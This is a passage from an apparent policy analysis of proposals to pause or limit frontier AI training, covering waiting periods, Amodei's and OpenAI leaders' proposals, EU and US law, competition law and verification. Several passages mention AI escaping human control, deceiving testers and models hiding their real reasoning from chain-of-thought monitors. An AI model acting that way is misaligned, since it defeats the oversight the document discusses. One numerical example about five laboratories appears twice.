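| That the thresholds in Anthropic's 2023 safety policy were too ambiguous | Nearly two and a half years | Neither |

Two weeks is enough to run planned tests and to notice faults that appear soon after people start using a model. It is too short for an outside investigation like METR's, which would fit into the longer period if the evaluators had access from the first day. Neither period is long enough to discover that a whole research direction is mistaken, because that usually requires comparing several models, and sometimes requires years of results.

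A longer wait would still help indirectly with that kind of error, because fewer models would depend on one another by the time somebody noticed the problem, and the laboratory would have less to undo. But some faults may appear only when a model does capability research, which the ban prevents during the wait. Evaluators could reduce this problem by giving the model realistic research tasks in isolation and discarding the results.

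The exemption for safety work gives safety researchers a two-week head start with the best model available. They are therefore also the first to rely on a model that nobody has had much time to examine, and they may use it to write the tests and monitors for its successors. Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. OpenAI trained models to follow people's instructions partly to make the models safer, and that work led to ChatGPT. Under Anthropic's rule, somebody has to decide whether a project like that may use a new model on the first day, and the researchers who want the model will usually describe the project themselves.

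## Laws and agreements that would bind all developers

Anthropic can shorten its 14-day wait at any time, and its rivals do not have to observe one. A law could make a wait binding on all of them. Under the decision rule, a change of direction is justified when the chance of error reaches 45 per cent, or 25 per cent if rivals stop too. If a law covering most rivals cut F, the loss to rivals, from 4 to 1, the threshold would be 30 per cent.

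For society, however, stopping was worthwhile once the chance of error reached 5 per cent. A laboratory that put the chance at 10 per cent would expect stopping to avoid a loss of 2 at a cost of 5, so it would prefer to continue even if every rival had stopped. To make it stop, a rule would need a penalty with an expected value of more than 3. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty itself would have to exceed 6.

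### The employees' letter and Amodei's five principles

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of July 2026, appealed for coordination but left others to work out the terms.

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a law for companies at or near the frontier. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises its five principles in detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
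2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block training, internal use or release if it found the risk unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers would observe Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.
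5. An agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and block any model that crossed a threshold without meeting them.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei was open to limiting computing power but preferred blocking models, because blocking gives developers a reason to build safer ones. He suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when to block a model.

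Under these principles, the government could stop a training run before anyone was in immediate danger. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would make intervention much harder. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only a federal judge in Washington, DC, could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The model would have to pose an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The draft barred every other agency from stopping a model's development or use.

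The breach of Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, so it would probably not have met that standard. The Commerce Department could have asked for a suspension only by showing that something far worse was imminent. Anthropic may have changed its position between October and November, or it may have written the draft to be acceptable to Congress.

The essay and the draft also differ on state laws. The draft would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and companies to stay liable for harm even when they comply with it. thezvi agrees on both points but doubts that mandatory risk reports would achieve much, since a company could satisfy the law without revealing anything useful.

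### Pachocki's limits based on perplexity

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI better. He wanted to measure progress partly by perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts text better. Log-perplexity is the average, over the tokens of a test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it.

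The table shows scores that OpenAI has published or forecast, as reported by Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The probabilities follow from the scores, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
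|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

The differences look small, but Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The last row is his forecast of where new abilities will emerge, not the limit he wants. He didn't name a first limit or a date. His example of a milestone for going further is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

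Scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative log probabilities that add up to 80. If one divides the passage into 80 tokens and the other into 100, the first scores 1.0 and the second scores 0.8, which makes the second appear far more advanced. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy.

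Choosing the test text is harder. OpenAI got its figures by testing on its private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. If OpenAI published the code, other laboratories could train on it and spoil the test. An outside body could keep a test text secret and run every laboratory's models on it, but the laboratories would have to let it use their unreleased models.

A limit on perplexity would also have missed most of the recent progress in AI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Perplexity measures pre-training, while most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and reasoning. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki accepts that developers need other measurements too, and regulators would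 have had to rely mainly on those in this case.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman raised two further objections. A laboratory could make a model worse at predicting text while barely reducing the abilities the laboratory cares about. Researchers would also keep discovering better algorithms during a stop, which their laboratory could use as soon as the stop ended, or which a rival could steal. He would prefer to cap computing power. But a METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking personally, thinks perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, is a better guide than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently.

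### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that the limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, and the first test would be whether people could still monitor the model.

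The two men wrote that laboratories alone should not decide how far AI may exceed people. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that their plan relies on standards that companies would agree among themselves. The plan gives governments no specific role and doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. It also doesn't explain how to measure a model "relative to people". Perplexity can rank models, but it doesn't measure how much cleverer than a person any of them is.

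OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had been more specific about enforcement. It suggested limiting how fast frontier AI could improve each year and called for an international authority, like the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect the largest projects, require audits and restrict the use of their systems.

| Proposal | What triggers a stop | Who decides | How anyone checks | What lets work resume |
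|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Amodei | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold without matching safeguards | A federal agency | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Meeting the safety requirements |
| Pachocki | An agreed limit, partly on perplexity | Developers jointly | Shared testing and transparency standards, no named verifier | A milestone in monitoring AI |
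| Altman and Brockman | A threshold relative to human intelligence | Developers, guided by society | No named verifier | Evidence of sufficient safeguards |

### What governments could do in December 2026

No law in force clearly allows a government to stop a training run at an American laboratory because the model is too dangerous.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to binding all developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine these models, fine their developers and require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. There seems to be no public case of the Commission using any of these powers on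 a frontier model.

The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it gives the Commission no general power to halt training. But losing European customers would matter to any large laboratory, probably more than the maximum fine of 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. That fine would be about $2 billion for a company earning $68 billion a year, as Anthropic was in the autumn.

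American states mostly require disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents and the risks of using models internally. Fines reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). New York's legislature originally voted to ban releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban. Illinois also requires outside audits.

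The US government has shown that it can stop people using a finished model. The News International reports that export restrictions forced Anthropic to halt access to two models on 12 June 2026, and that access resumed on 1 July. Representative Ted Lieu complained that officials had "awkwardly" relied on an export law, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). He supported a bill to create a formal response to AI incidents, ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete shutdown. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

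The White House accord of 29 September has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as relying on self-regulation by the six companies that signed. Amodei welcomed it but argued that the public would be at risk if even one company broke its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

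The United States and China have agreed only to talk about AI, and neither has promised to limit training. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that they planned a channel for AI incidents and further discussions. Either government could use such a channel to warn the other about an accident in its own laboratories.

| Measure | Strongest power or duty | Can it stop a training run? |
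|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Withdrawing a model from the European market | Not directly |
| California and New York | Disclosure, with fines | No |
| Illinois | Outside audits | No |
| US export controls | Blocking access to a model | Not shown |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | Only if the company agrees |
| US–China dialogue | Exchanging information | No |

### Competition law

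Competition authorities punish rivals that agree to produce less, and an agreement not to train better models looks much the same. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding, although the association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

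In September, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law would solve most of the problem, since companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring, and American companies are allowed to lobby for one together. Shared methods for testing models are also easier to defend than a joint decision to stop training. Competition law is therefore a bigger obstacle to Pachocki's proposal, and to Altman and Brockman's, than to Amodei's.

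### Checking compliance in other countries

HotAir objects that Amodei's law would bind only American laboratories, and that Chinese companies would never admit Western auditors. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index. If that ranking reflects the models' general ability, the United States would soon lose its lead during a long pause by American laboratories.

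Governments can do without auditors if they limit only what they can detect from outside. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. OpenAI's 2023 proposal to track computing power and energy follows similar reasoning, since the largest training runs need huge data centres. But a treaty of this kind would miss better algorithms and smaller runs. It could not enforce a limit on perplexity or a waiting period before using a new model for research, because both depend on what happens inside a laboratory. METR's investigation at Anthropic took 11 weeks, even though Anthropic had invited it in.

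Amodei's alternative is to keep the United States far enough ahead of China that it can slow down. InfoCom reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and end remote access from China to data centres. These restrictions could preserve the American lead without Chinese cooperation, but they could also make cooperation harder to get. China's state-run Global Times called his September essay a "Cold War playbook". But China's AI safety framework warns that AI is beginning to accelerate its own improvement, so the two governments share at least one concern.

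### Opposition in Washington

Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress to override many state laws on it, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). Democrats made large gains in November's elections, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* predicts that the new Congress will clash with Trump over AI. He can veto bills it passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

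Although the administration refuses to slow AI down, its June export restrictions kept two leading models off the market for more than two weeks when it saw a security threat. A law that presented a stop as a response to a particular dangerous model might therefore have a better chance than one that set a general pace.

Some politicians consider Amodei's plan too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban would avoid arguments about when work could resume, but Congress would still have to define superintelligence and would give up any benefits of a system that later proved safe.

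### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

HotAir accuses Anthropic of designing rules that its own associates would enforce. The article supports this partly with personal allegations that deserve little weight, but few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and many of their staff know people at the laboratories. METR, which takes no payment, contradicted Anthropic's account of its own acceleration, which is some evidence against the charge. Anthropic's October draft would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but an evaluator that wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

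The definition of a frontier model determines how many newcomers a law would burden. HotAir reports that sample legislation from Anthropic used a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, whereas today's leading models take about 10^27 to train. Under that threshold, a company using 1 per cent of a leader's computing power would count as a frontier developer. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. Amodei says the rules he supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies, but a higher threshold would make that claim more credible. California also limits its heaviest duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would protect small companies even if the cost of computing fell.

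### When the regulator is wrong

A regulator with the power to stop training could make the same mistakes as a laboratory. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan, because Amodei doesn't explain how to ensure that officials use this power well. They could block a harmless model, or approve a dangerous one and be slow to admit the mistake, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

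Safeguards against one of these errors tend to make the other more likely. The October draft protects companies from needless stops by requiring a judge's approval and an imminent catastrophe, but once a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to act. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* prefers flexible standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which usually develops them with industry and keeps revising them. Officials could easily correct mistakes in these standards, but companies could ignore even a sound standard because compliance is usually voluntary. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct suggests a compromise in which a stop is compulsory but expires after a few months unless the agency renews it with fresh evidence.

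That would work only if someone could say what the evidence should show. Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, an agency would have to renew the stop indefinitely or let it lapse without knowing whether it is safe to resume.

### One method for the whole industry

A common rule can also spread a mistake to every laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five laboratories use five different safety methods, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being unsound. There is a 67 per cent chance that at least one laboratory is using an unsound method, but only a 0.03 per cent chance that all five are. If a law makes them all use the same one of these methods, both chances become 20 per cent.

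If five laboratories each had an independent 20 per cent chance of choosing an unsound safety method, the chance that at least one would do so is 67 per cent. A law requiring them all to use the same method would reduce that to 20 per cent, if the required method were no more likely to be unsound. This is an improvement when a single unsafe laboratory could cause a catastrophe. But if the required method were unsound, the laboratories would have no other method to compare it with, and no competitor could demonstrate a better one. For example, if the law required chain-of-thought monitors and models learned to keep their real reasoning out of what they write, every laboratory would miss the same warning.

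Nuclear power shows how hard it is to remove a technical assumption once it is in the rules. American regulators wrote their licensing rules mainly for light-water reactors, which made other designs harder to license. In 2019 Congress told them to write rules that would suit any design, and gave them until the end of 2027. AI rules that set limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, could create a similar problem for LeCun's approach. A system that learns mainly from video has no comparable score, so it might fall outside the limit or be unable to prove that it complies.

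Altman and Brockman say common standards must accommodate different technical approaches. A law could do this by specifying a result, such as detecting a model's attempts to deceive its testers, and letting each company choose how to achieve it. Inspectors would then have to judge whether an unfamiliar method worked, which takes more skill than confirming that a company ran a required test.
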